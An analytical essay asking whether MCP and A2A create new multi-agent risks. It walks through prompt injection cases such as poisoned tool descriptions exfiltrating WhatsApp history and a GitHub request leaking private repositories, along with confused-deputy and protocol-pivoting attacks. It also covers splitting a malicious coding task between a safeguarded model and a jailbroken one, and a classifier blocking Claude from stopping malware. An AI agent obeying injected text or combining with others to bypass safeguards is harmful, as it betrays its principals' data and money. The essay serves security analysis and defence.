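# Do the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent create new multi-agent risks or enlarge single-agent ones?

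## What the two protocols connect, and what is in dispute

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A) are open standards that connect AI agents to other software. An agent here is a language model that uses software tools to work on a task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024 to give AI applications a common way to reach tools and data. Google released A2A in April 2025 to let agents find other agents and hand them tasks, even when those agents belong to a different company. Developers often use the two together, and researchers disagree about whether the combination creates new kinds of risk or only enlarges the risks that single agents already pose.

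Suppose a bicycle maker runs a purchasing agent. The agent reads stock levels from the company's database through MCP. When brake pads run low, it orders more from a wholesaler's sales agent through A2A.

### Principals, prompts and permissions

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The purchasing agent's principal is the bicycle maker, and the sales agent's is the wholesaler.

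The model inside an agent works from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. For the purchasing agent, this text includes the company's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the stock figures the agent has just fetched. The model receives all of this as one sequence of words, and models do not reliably distinguish the words that carry their principal's authority from the rest.

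Prompt injection exploits that weakness with text from an untrusted source, which the model obeys as if it were an instruction from its principal. In direct prompt injection, the attacker addresses the model. For example, a customer might tell the wholesaler's sales agent to forget its price list and sell everything for one cent. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the text somewhere the model will later read it. An attacker might add a line to an online parts catalogue instructing any AI buyer to double its order, and the purchasing agent would obey it when looking up a part number.

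Access control is the set of rules about who may do what in a computer system. The bicycle maker's rules might let the purchasing agent read the stock table and place orders, but not open the payroll.

A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Suppose a temporary warehouse worker may edit stock notes but may not order anything. The worker writes in a note that the firm urgently needs 500 saddles, and the purchasing agent orders them. This trick is a prompt injection, but the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a confused deputy that involves only a login system and no language model. A proxy server passes requests from many client programs to an outside service, using one fixed identity for all of them. New clients can register with the proxy automatically, and the user's browser may still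 hold a cookie that records an earlier consent. A malicious client can exploit this combination to obtain an authorization code without the user's proper consent.

### How MCP works

Before MCP, a developer connecting several AI models to several tools had to write a separate connector for each pairing, so twelve models and fifty tools could need 600 connectors. Because MCP is a shared standard, each model and each tool needs only one adapter, 62 in all. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of A2A, describes this as a change from an N × M problem to an N + M one.

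MCP has three parts. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools or data. A client is a component inside the host that handles the connection to exactly one server. If the bicycle maker's host connects to a stock database and an email system, it runs two clients.

According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the client first asks its server for a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a formal specification of its inputs. The stock server might offer a tool named "get_stock", described as "Returns the number of units on hand for a part number". The host then combines the tools from all its servers into a single registry that is available to the model, so the model reads text that server authors wrote.

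The model's output determines when the agent uses a tool. When the purchasing agent has to check the stock of brake pads, its model produces a call to "get_stock" with the part number as the argument. The client sends the call to the server, which queries the database and returns the answer, "14 units", as text. The host adds this answer to the context window, and the model continues from there, perhaps by comparing 14 with the company's minimum of 50 and concluding that it should reorder.

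The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes it a design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and that only the host holds the full history. This stops the email server from reading the stock database directly. But the descriptions and results from both servers go to the same model, so a hostile instruction in an email can change what the agent does with its stock tool or its ordering tool.

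The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) shows that the maintainers have this in mind. Clients must treat tool annotations (optional notes about how a tool behaves) as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. There should always be a human who can refuse a tool call, and clients should validate results before passing them to the model. In a technical standard, "must" marks an obligation and "should" a recommendation, so a company that lets its purchasing agent run overnight with nobody watching goes against the recommendation but does not break the protocol.

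### How A2A works

A2A assumes that agents cannot inspect one another. The standard's term for this is opaque execution. Agents work together based on the abilities they declare and the information they exchange, without showing each other their reasoning, memory or tools. The rule serves a commercial purpose by letting companies that use different software cooperate while protecting what each regards as its intellectual property. According to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), the calling agent receives a card, a task number and the states through which the task passes.

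Lotfi and colleagues, who found eleven vulnerabilities in the specification, divide an exchange into six stages: discovery, authentication, initiation, execution, interruption and termination.

Discovery begins with the Agent Card, a file that the wholesaler publishes at a fixed location on its web domain. The card lists the sales agent's name and skills, the addresses where other agents can reach it and how they must log in. The wholesaler writes the card itself and may add a cryptographic signature. A signature helps a reader confirm who issued the card, but it is not evidence that the agent has the skills listed.

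The purchasing agent then logs in by a method that the card names, for instance with a secret key that the wholesaler gave the bicycle maker. This login covers only the connection between these two agents. If the sales agent then contacts a courier's agent, that connection has its own login.

The purchasing agent then sends a message asking for 200 pairs of brake pads by Friday. The sales agent can answer a simple question with a single message, but for a longer job it opens a task, which has an identifier, a history and a state. The purchasing agent can follow the task by asking for updates at intervals, keeping a connection open to receive them, or registering an address where the sales agent sends notifications. If the wholesaler has run out of that model, the sales agent can mark the task as needing more input and ask whether a substitute will do. Work resumes once the purchasing agent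 replies, and this exchange can repeat without limit.

A task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. Its output comes back as an artifact, in this case an order confirmation with a price and a delivery date. The bicycle maker cannot see how the sales agent produced the confirmation. The agent may have checked the wholesaler's own database through MCP, or it may have passed the delivery to the courier's agent, which passed it to another agent. A sequence in which each agent hands part of a task to the next is called a delegation chain.

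### Tools, counterparts and the line between them

Lotfi and colleagues say the main difference between the protocols is trust. They describe MCP servers as subordinate providers of tools under the host's full control, and remote A2A agents as autonomous peers. A host may fully control a server that runs on the same computer, but it has less control over a remote one. For example, Sentry, an error-tracking company, runs its MCP server on its own platform. A host that connects to it can choose what to send but not what the server does next. So both protocols can connect systems run by different companies.

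A firmer difference is whom the other side works for. By default, MCP connects one agent to many tools, and a stock database gains nothing from how many brake pads are ordered. The wholesaler's agent acts for a principal who profits from larger orders at higher prices. Even with no attacker involved, it can serve that principal faithfully and still pursue a different goal from the purchasing agent's. A2A is built to allow agents with separate owners, though a company can also use it between two of its own departments.

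The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP*, an explanation from the protocol's developers, recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents. It describes tools as taking well-defined inputs and behaving predictably, and agents as planning, remembering and holding long conversations. But MCP does not enforce this division. An MCP server is any program that answers in the right format, and it may call a language model before answering. If the wholesaler offered a tool named "request_quote" and used its own model to work out every quote, the purchasing agent would be bargaining with another agent, though the interface labels it a tool.

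Recent changes have made this arrangement easier to overlook. MCP's sampling feature lets a server request text from the host's model through the host, which can inspect the request. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) marks sampling as deprecated, meaning that it still works but new software should not adopt it, and advises servers to connect directly to a model provider instead. If a server does this, the host can't see the requests it sends to its model.

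MCP is also gaining features for agents that call other agents. The protocol's lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), write in *The New MCP Roadmap* that its authorization system assumes a person will approve access in a browser. They add that callers are increasingly agents that act for an absent user or delegate narrower authority to sub-agents, and they plan a standard way for servers to recognise such agents. Whether an exchange involves one agent or several therefore depends on the systems behind the interface, and the protocol used is only an initial indication.

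### Governance and current versions

The companies that created the two protocols have handed both to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for open-source projects. Google gave it A2A in June 2025, and IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August. MCP joined the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. A2A moved into the same body on 17 August 2026, though the two protocols remain separate standards. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), the Agentic AI Foundation had by then grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

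A2A's first stable specification, version 1.0, dates from March 2026. It added signed Agent Cards and a way for agents on different versions of the protocol to agree on which one to use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) lists companies that already use the protocol. Huawei uses it to connect Celia, the assistant in its phone operating system, to agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat uses it to connect with the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers, so users can ask the assistant to send a message or start a call. The foundation has an interest in promoting A2A, and its list gives little idea of how much traffic passes between companies, but it does show that agents with different owners already interact through the protocol.

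The current version of MCP is dated 28 July 2026. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) explains that the largest change is that the protocol is now stateless, so each request contains everything a server needs to process it and the server no longer has to remember a session. If a server must keep track of something, such as a half-filled shopping basket, it issues an identifier, which the model passes back with the next call. Servers that require a login should then check the caller's permission each time, because a caller may know the identifier without having the right to use it.

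Other parts of the revision tighten access control. A client must not reuse credentials from one login server with another. If a login server identifies itself in its response, the client must check that identity before continuing. Tool names now appear in the header of a web request, so a company's gateway can block a particular tool without reading the whole message. Tool descriptions and results still enter the model's context window.

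*A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next version, so the July revision is still current in December 2026. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 5 billion downloads of the software kits developers use to build MCP programs, over 4.5 billion of them in the past year. Automated systems download these kits repeatedly, so the total is a poor measure of the number of users, but use has clearly grown quickly.

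### The two views

In the security view, the risks of MCP and A2A are known failures of single agents and of access control, above all prompt injection and confused deputies. On this view, the protocols enlarge these risks by giving an attacker more places to plant text and more systems to reach, but they do not create a new kind of risk.

According to the interaction view, connecting agents creates kinds of failure that a single agent does not have, including failures to cooperate when nobody is attacking. A system of connected agents could then fail even if each agent passed every test on its own.

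Whether it is enough to secure each agent separately depends on which view is right. If the security view is right, the bicycle maker can protect its purchasing agent and the wholesaler can protect its sales agent, without either company examining what the two agents do together. If the interaction view is right, someone also has to test the agents together, and neither company can see everything it would be testing because of opaque execution.

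## The case that these are ordinary security failures

Simon Willison (2025) argues in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* that the weaknesses researchers were finding in MCP appear whenever someone gives a language model tools and also lets it read text from strangers, so they are not specific to the protocol. Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, before MCP existed.

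### Instructions and data arrive as one text

Most software can keep commands apart from data. Databases are the standard example. In an SQL injection attack, someone fills in a form field that expects data, such as a surname, with commands in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. If the program pastes the entry straight into its query, the database runs the commands. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the entry separately, marked as a value, so the database never treats it as a command.

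Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C warns security engineers not to rely on the comparison. A language model has no separate channel for values; it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to favour its principal's instructions or by labelling outside text as data, but neither method enforces a boundary between instructions and data.

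David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose request it is carrying out, but nobody knows how to make a language model do this reliably. On the security view, the weakness lies in one model reading one text, and connecting agents did not create it, though that does not mean a solution is close.

AI products were vulnerable to data theft through injected text before MCP existed. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists fourteen affected products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025. Eleven of those cases came before MCP's release in November 2024.

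### Replacing a hostile agent with a hostile page

Suppose a criminal takes over the wholesaler's sales agent and has it add a line to an order confirmation for brake pads, telling the purchasing agent to send over the prices that other suppliers charge. The criminal could also put that line on a web page that the purchasing agent reads while looking up a part number, with no sales agent involved. The purchasing agent's model would receive the same words, have the same tools and be able to leak the same prices. If the attack works just as well from the page, the sales agent was only a way to deliver the text.

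Willison makes this argument about a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs. The user's AI application was connected to a WhatsApp MCP server and to a second MCP server controlled by an attacker, which offered a harmless tool for fetching a fact of the day. After the user approved the tool, the attacker changed its description to include instructions for the model to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and attach the user's message history. Willison then suggests that an attacker without a server could try sending the user similar instructions in a WhatsApp message. The model would read the message through the legitimate WhatsApp server, which also provides the tools to forward the history.

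Willison posed this second version as a question and did not report testing it. But *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (Willison, 2025) describes another Invariant Labs demonstration that worked this way, with no hostile server or agent involved. The researchers posted a public request on GitHub, a site where developers share code, asking for more information about a project's author. A model connected to GitHub's official MCP server read the request, looked through the author's private projects and published descriptions of them.

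MCP does differ from earlier ways of giving tools to a model. The main difference, according to Embrace The Red's *MCP*, a post on a security research blog, is that an application discovers which tools a server offers while the application is running. This let the fact-of-the-day tool change after approval. Willison proposes that clients show users each tool description and alert them when it changes.

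A hostile agent also has an advantage over a fixed page because it can read a refusal and try again in different words. A2A allows this for as long as a task stays open. But a patient person emailing the purchasing agent could do the same, so the attack doesn't depend on the sender being an agent. It would if models gave a message more weight because it came from another agent, which experiments would have to test.

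### Permissions limit the harm

An attacker who controls the model can still act only through the tools that the model's principal provided. David C describes the worst case as what would happen if the attacker had those tools directly. If the purchasing agent can read stock levels and spend up to €5,000 a day, a perfect injection can at most reveal stock levels and waste €5,000 a day. The bicycle maker can work out this limit without predicting how the model will behave.

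An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Willison mainly objects that MCP encourages users to combine tools from many sources, so a user can assemble the trifecta from tools that are each safe alone.

A2A makes the trifecta harder to avoid. A conversation with another company's agent brings in outside text and sends text out, so it already meets two of the three conditions. The bicycle maker can't remove either without ending the conversation, but it can keep private data, such as rival suppliers' prices, away from the agent that talks to the wholesaler.

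The trifecta covers only data theft. Willison notes that an agent whose tools can do damage without leaking anything may be in trouble as soon as it reads a malicious instruction. For example, an injected order for 500 saddles reveals no secrets, but the bicycle maker still has to pay for them.

### The remedies are old

Security engineers already have standard ways to handle programs they can't fully trust. Least privilege gives a program only the permissions its task requires. Input checks reject values a program should never receive, such as an order for a negative quantity. Authentication at each hop in a delegation chain means every agent verifies who is calling it, and each agent must also check what that caller may request.

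David C recommends putting such limits in ordinary code, which enforces them whatever the model produces. The article also endorses a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. An assistant reading emails from strangers would then have no more power than a stranger. The rule is awkward to apply to the purchasing agent, which has to read the wholesaler's quote before it can order. The bicycle maker could let the agent propose an order and have a separate program check the price and quantity against fixed limits before sending it.

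Willison is much less confident about filters that try to recognise malicious text, because even if a filter stops 95% of attacks, an attacker can keep rewording the message until one version gets through. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that relies on the model itself. They wrote 792 malicious prompts aimed at real flaws in MCP servers and gave them to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Without a defence, 56.61% of attempts succeeded. Adding security warnings to the tool descriptions and having the model reconsider each call before making it cut the rate to 0.04%, and only one of the prompts still worked. That is a large improvement, but the attackers Willison has in mind would study that prompt and write more like it.

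MCP can also be part of the defence. Willison wrote in September 2026, in *39 posts tagged “model-context-protocol”*, that the protocol makes it easier to control which services an agent can reach, to keep login keys from it and to record what it does. For agents that run unattended, Willison endorsed other familiar measures in August 2026, including running the agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment), restricting its network access and keeping passwords from it.

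### What the published flaws look like

If the security view is right, the flaws reported in MCP software should be familiar ones. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched the CVE database, a public register of known software flaws. Their search up to February 2026 returned 119 records, many about unrelated products that share the initials MCP. After checking, they kept 24. Shi and colleagues ran a similar search and added problems users had reported on GitHub, which gave them 53 flaws in 45 open-source MCP servers. Both teams drew on public records from the same period, so adding their totals would probably count some flaws twice.

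| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | He and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | The server runs the caller's text as a system command | 7 | 27 |
| Path traversal | A file name leads outside the permitted folder | 5 | 9 |
| Remote code execution or code injection | The caller makes the software run code of the caller's choice | 4 | 2 |
| Unauthorized access | The software does not check who may do what | 2 | 6 |
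| DNS rebinding | A web address changes its destination to get past a check | 2 | 4 |
| Server-side request forgery | The server fetches an address that it should refuse | – | 3 |
| SQL injection | The database runs the caller's text as a command | – | 2 |
| Other | | 4 | – |
| Total | | 24 | 53 |

All the named types of flaw are older than MCP. He and colleagues trace 18 of their 24 flaws to poor input checking. One was in Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a program that tracks versions of code. The server passed arguments from its callers straight to Git, so a crafted argument could make the computer run other commands and send out private files. An attacker could supply that argument by controlling the client or by injecting a prompt. Anthropic fixed the flaw by cleaning the arguments before passing them to Git.

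The first MCP flaw that the US government listed as exploited by attackers was also a familiar kind of authentication failure. The login check in LiteLLM, a program made by BerriAI, failed open, meaning that the software let the caller through when the check went wrong. The cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September 2026, according to Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026).

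Larger surveys find similar problems, but their totals can include many weaknesses that nobody could exploit. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) reports 15,962 possible weaknesses in 191 servers, and the most common, at 30.4%, was missing authorization. *Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser, examined more than 19,000 collections of MCP server code and found that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities identified by an AI system were exploitable.

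Running the tools gives firmer evidence. *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) describes ToFu, a project that fed awkward inputs to the tools of 273 servers and checked whether the tools kept to their stated limits. It confirmed 253 flaws in 118 of the servers. Many tools had a stated restriction, such as staying inside one folder, that their code did not enforce. The researchers concluded that tools should treat every argument written by a model as potentially hostile.

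*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 MCP servers on the public internet and found that 91.8% did not use OAuth, a standard system for granting access. Padilla argues that MCP also allows attacks with no direct equivalent in web security. One hides a malicious instruction in a tool description, which Willison classes as a specialised form of prompt injection. Another reaches forbidden files by abusing the cursor, a marker for which part of a long list the server should return next. This is path traversal by a new route. Padilla is right that existing scanners may not test for these attacks, but testing a single server can fill that gap.

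The July 2026 revision of MCP opened another route of this kind because servers now issue identifiers in place of sessions. Kale (2026) warns in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that an attacker could use prompt injection to read or plant such an identifier and then use it like a password. Kale, who builds agent systems, still describes the result as the "same family of failures".

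The counts in these records show that MCP software has many ordinary flaws, but they don't rule out other kinds of failure in connected agents. A vulnerability register lists defects in particular products, so it has no obvious place for a failure between two agents that both work as designed.

### One flaw in five organisations

In October 2026 the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin announced that five organisations had fixed the same type of flaw in their MCP servers after he reported it. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) names them as Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia.

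The flaw is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which a server fetches a web address for a caller without checking where the address leads. Suppose the bicycle maker has an MCP tool that downloads product sheets. The tool runs inside the company network, so it can also reach the payroll system, which outsiders cannot reach. An attacker injects a prompt that makes the agent give the tool the payroll system's address, and the tool fetches the page. On a cloud computer, the same attack can reach an internal service that gives out login credentials.

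Google's case, CVE-2026-14540, was less obvious. Its MCP Toolbox cleaned the input it received from users. But Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) explains that the code that fetched pages followed redirects without checking the new destination. A redirect is a website's reply that sends the visitor to a different address. An attacker could therefore supply a crafted path that looked acceptable but caused the website to redirect the toolbox to an internal address.

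Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10 for severity, and the July 2026 record lists no known attacks. Either an attacker or a "malicious data-driven prompt" could trigger it, so the server was unsafe whether or not a language model was using it. Google's fix restricts which network addresses the toolbox may contact and guards against DNS rebinding.

JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents. One fetched only from approved websites, while the other fetched any address a caller supplied. The bank had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched caller-supplied addresses, so the adaptation introduced the mistake.

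Mohiuddin had argued in May 2026 that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all make the same mistake. The five fixes support that prediction, but they are weak evidence of how common the flaw is, because one researcher went looking for it. They also closely fit the view that these are ordinary security failures. MCP encourages developers to turn powerful operations into tools that a model can call, which gives an old mistake more places to occur. Each owner could find and repair the mistake by examining its own server.

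### Is "protocol pivoting" a new attack?

Mohiuddin has also made a claim that seems to support the other side. In his preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (May 2026), he claims to have found a new class of attack on systems that use several agent protocols. An attacker gets in through one protocol and exploits the trust between protocols to gain abilities that only another protocol provides.

In the first of the preprint's three scenarios, an attacker moves from MCP to A2A. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), which Mohiuddin wrote under the name Anas Mohiuddin Syed, describes this kind of attack step by step. An agent using MCP reads an injected instruction that makes it call a tool on an internal service. The agent then delegates a task to a second agent, which accepts because it trusts the first. Finally, the second agent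 negotiates with an outside company under the first agent's identity.

The opening steps are an ordinary prompt injection. The later ones are a confused deputy attack, because the second agent uses its authority for someone who has none. Network attackers have long done something similar by breaking into one computer and using its logins to reach the next. Security engineers call this lateral movement, and Syed uses the same term for protocol pivoting. The standard defence is for the second agent to check what the original principal authorised instead of relying on who passed the message along.

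In the second scenario, which goes from A2A to MCP, a malicious agent impersonates a trusted one and uses that position to introduce capabilities on the MCP side. The impersonation is an authentication failure. Signed Agent Cards make impersonation harder if the receiving agent verifies the signature. The rest of the attack depends on misplaced trust in the content the impostor supplies.

In the third scenario, text that arrives through one protocol changes what an agent does through another. This scenario is the easiest to explain, because both protocols deliver text to the same context window.

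So none of the three scenarios involves anything beyond injection and misplaced trust. Syed's remaining claim is that protections designed for each protocol separately do not stop an attack that crosses between them. A company could check its MCP connections and its A2A connections, find each acceptable alone and still have an unsafe system. This difficulty is real and resembles what the interaction view predicts. But when one company runs all the agents in the chain, it can trace the permissions from end to end and close the gap. Syed leaves the subject for further analysis, and the document has no formal standing as an internet standard.

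### Where the argument stops

The security view attributes harm to an attacker, the text that the attacker planted and the permission that made it effective. Some failures involve none of these. Suppose the purchasing agent orders early whenever prices rise, to avoid paying more later, and the sales agent raises prices whenever orders increase. Each order then pushes up the price, which triggers another order. Both agents are following their principals' instructions and using permitted tools. A spending limit would cap the bicycle maker's loss, but no input check or login would prevent the cycle, because every message is genuine.

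A case Willison discussed in August 2026 falls between the two views. An attack had led Claude, Anthropic's model, to start malicious software on a computer. Claude noticed and tried to stop the software, but a separate safety classifier, which had allowed it to start, blocked the command to end it. A reader pointed out that Claude had not obeyed a malicious instruction from the website, and Willison agreed that this was not a classic prompt injection. There was an attacker, and a sandbox would have limited the damage, but the software kept running because of how the agent and its safeguard interacted.

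Someone must also be able to apply the remedies. Willison already objects that MCP leaves ordinary users to work out which combinations of tools are dangerous, but those users can at least see which tools they have installed. A2A's opaque execution lets the bicycle maker see only its own half of the system. Neither company can tell whether the whole system has the lethal trifecta, and neither can change the other's permissions.

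A defender of the security view can reply that the bicycle maker doesn't need to see the other half. It can treat everything it sends to the wholesaler as public and everything it receives as hostile. That protects its supplier prices, which the wholesaler doesn't need to know. It works less well for the delivery address and the date when stock will run out, because the sales agent needs the address to fill the order and the date to judge its urgency. Once the bicycle maker has shared them, their safety depends on how the wholesaler and any agent further down the chain have set their permissions.

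## The case that connection opens new kinds of failure

The bicycle maker's dependence on permissions it can't see illustrates a broader claim. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025, since revised), Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues argue that security in multi-agent systems is non-compositional, meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. They call this problem "structurally different from anything preceding it". It is easy to prove that safe agents can form an unsafe system but harder to show that the problem is new, because computer security researchers have studied similar failures since the 1980s.

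### What non-compositional means

Some properties of parts carry over to the whole, and others do not. If no part of a bicycle contains lead, the bicycle contains no lead. But a bicycle can weigh 12 kilograms even if no part weighs more than 2.

Let P(A) mean that agent A has the safety property P, and let A + B be the system formed by connecting agents A and B. P is compositional if P(A) and P(B) always imply P(A + B), and non-compositional if P(A) and P(B) are true but P(A + B) is false for at least one pair. A proof that P is non-compositional shows that testing each agent separately can't guarantee the safety of the connected system. It doesn't show that most connected systems are unsafe, because a single pair is enough for the proof.

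Spera (2026) gives such a proof in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. Each agent starts with a set of capabilities, and rules specify which capabilities together produce another. The agent's closure is its starting set plus every capability it can gain by applying the rules repeatedly. An agent is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

Spera's smallest example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and f is the forbidden one. Its one rule is that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ can't apply the rule, so each is safe alone, but the two agents together can reach f.

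### A leak that needs two agents

Suppose agent A belongs to the bicycle maker. It can read the company's confidential files but can write only to agent B, which belongs to a marketing agency. Agent B can publish on the web but can't read any files. Property P is that nothing from the confidential files reaches the public.

A tester examines two agents separately. Agent A passes because even a malicious prompt can't make it publish a supplier's prices, since it has no publishing tool and nobody is receiving its messages. Agent B also passes, because although a malicious prompt can make it publish any information it has, none of that information is confidential.

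The bicycle maker then connects them. Agent A asks agent B to announce a spring sale and mentions, as background, that the wholesaler has cut the price of brake pads to €4 a pair. Agent B publishes a post that explains why the sale is possible and includes the price. Information from the files has now reached the public through the two agents. Neither agent could have made it public alone, and neither exceeded its permissions.

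In Spera's terms, u₁ is reading the files, u₂ is publishing and f is the leak. But Spera's model assumes that connected agents pool all their capabilities. In practice, agent A might never mention the price, or agent B might not publish it. The proof therefore shows what the connected agents could do, but not how likely they are to do it.

Spera also examined 900 task records from two public test collections and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests such combinations are common in ordinary work, but it doesn't measure how often they are dangerous.

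Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe the same kind of leak as a risk of normal operation, with no attacker involved. An agent with access to sensitive material writes a summary or a plan, and an agent with fewer privileges reads it. The rules that protect the original file don't automatically protect the summary or plan, even if a reader could work out the secret from it.

### One system or two owners

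A defender of the security view can reply that agents A and B form one system with badly combined permissions. If the bicycle maker gave a single agent both the confidential files and a publishing tool, that agent could leak the price too. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues themselves note, like Willison, that tools that are harmless individually can leak data when combined.

According to this reply, the test of agent A was also incomplete, because the tester treated a message to agent B as harmless without checking what agent B could do with it. A tester who knew about the publishing tool would have counted every message to agent B as a possible publication and failed agent A.

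This reply works well if one company owns both agents, because the company can list all the permissions, find the dangerous route and remove a link. The number of steps in Spera's method for computing a closure is roughly proportional to n + m × k, where n is the number of capabilities, m the number of rules and k the largest number of conditions in any rule. A computer can do this quickly even for a large system, if someone has the complete list.

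When the agents have different owners, perhaps nobody has that list, because opaque execution hides each agent's tools from the other. The calling agent has only a description of the other agent's skills, and Li and Xie (2025) point out in *From Glue-Code to Protocols* that such descriptions may be vague. The bicycle maker can't tell from "writes marketing copy" whether the copy goes to an editor or straight to the web. The agency could also add a publishing tool after the bicycle maker has checked the arrangement. And the agency may not know that the price of brake pads is confidential.

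Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that no single participant can see enough to design a defence for the whole system. Companies that make models don't see how their customers use them, companies that deploy agents don't see other companies' systems, and regulators see neither in enough detail.

The bicycle maker can still control what its own agent sends. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe an experiment by Abdelnabi and colleagues in which an AI assistant planned trips by talking to outside agents. The researchers put a three-layer firewall around the assistant. One layer forced incoming requests into a fixed format, another withheld personal details the task didn't need, and the third checked each proposed action. Leaks of private data fell from 70% to under 2%.

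That result is good evidence that one side can do a lot to protect itself without seeing inside the other. But the researchers built the firewall's rules from records of simulated conversations, both friendly and hostile, so they had to study the agents' interactions first. A firewall also can't withhold what the other agent needs for its work, such as the delivery address in the wholesaler's case.

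### Four sources of the problem

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues attribute non-compositionality to information asymmetries, network effects, emergent agency and shared state. They do not formally define these terms, and the four differ in how much they depend on there being several agents.

Information asymmetry means that agents have different information. In the leak, agent A could have been told that the price was confidential while agent B was not. A label on the price might solve this, but only if agent B received, correctly interpreted and followed it.

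Network effects amplify a small local disturbance as it passes between agents. A false stock figure might lead the purchasing agent to place one unnecessary order, after which the wholesaler increases production and the courier takes extra bookings.

Shared state is anything that several agents can read or change, such as a common memory or database. It helps agents coordinate, but an error in it or an attack on it can affect them all. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues give the example of heating and cooling controllers in one building. Each responds to temperature changes that the others caused, so the building may swing between heating and cooling. This failure can happen only with several controllers, but they don't have to use language models.

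Emergent agency is the idea that a connected system can have aims or abilities that none of its members has. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues that comes close to this. Jones's team gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refuses many harmful requests, and the easy but malicious parts to Llama 2 70B, a weaker model whose safeguards they had bypassed. When the task was to write code containing security flaws, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time.

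A list of permissions would not have revealed this danger, because it came from combining one model's skill with another's willingness. The experiment therefore supports the interaction view better than the leak does. But the models worked together only because an attacker divided the task between them, and a person with some programming skill could have done the easy parts without Llama. The experiment shows that testing models separately can underestimate what an attacker can do with them, but it doesn't show that connected agents develop aims of their own.

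Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment as an example of behaviour that nobody planned. Simulated agents competed over many rounds and learned to build shelters and use ramps to get past them. Those agents learned by training against one another, whereas the bicycle maker and the wholesaler would usually connect models that had already finished training. Such models can still adapt during a conversation, but the experiment is weak evidence about what they would do.

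### What MCP and A2A leave out

Most of the specific weaknesses Schroeder de Witt and colleagues find in the two protocols also fit the security view. In MCP, they list the familiar problem of malicious or altered tool descriptions, as well as tools that imitate trusted ones and programs that escape their sandbox. In A2A, they warn that agents usually treat Agent Cards as trusted data, which makes the cards a good place to hide an injected prompt. A2A has mechanisms for secure communication, but developers are largely responsible for implementing them correctly.

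A broader criticism is that neither protocol was designed to help agents coordinate. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, neither specifies enforceable limits on agents' actions, an auditable record of where information came from, or a way to detect collusion. Two agents can therefore follow A2A perfectly and still make decisions that work badly together.

Chopra and colleagues tried to fill part of this gap with the Ripple Effect Protocol. Agents using it share their decisions and their sensitivities, which are how those decisions would change if conditions did. The purchasing agent might tell the sales agent that it would halve its order if the price rose by 10%. In the researchers' tests, agents that shared this information reached compatible decisions faster and more stably than agents that only exchanged ordinary messages. But a sales agent could use the information to charge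 the highest price the bicycle maker would accept. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say that securing such a channel against manipulation remains an open problem.

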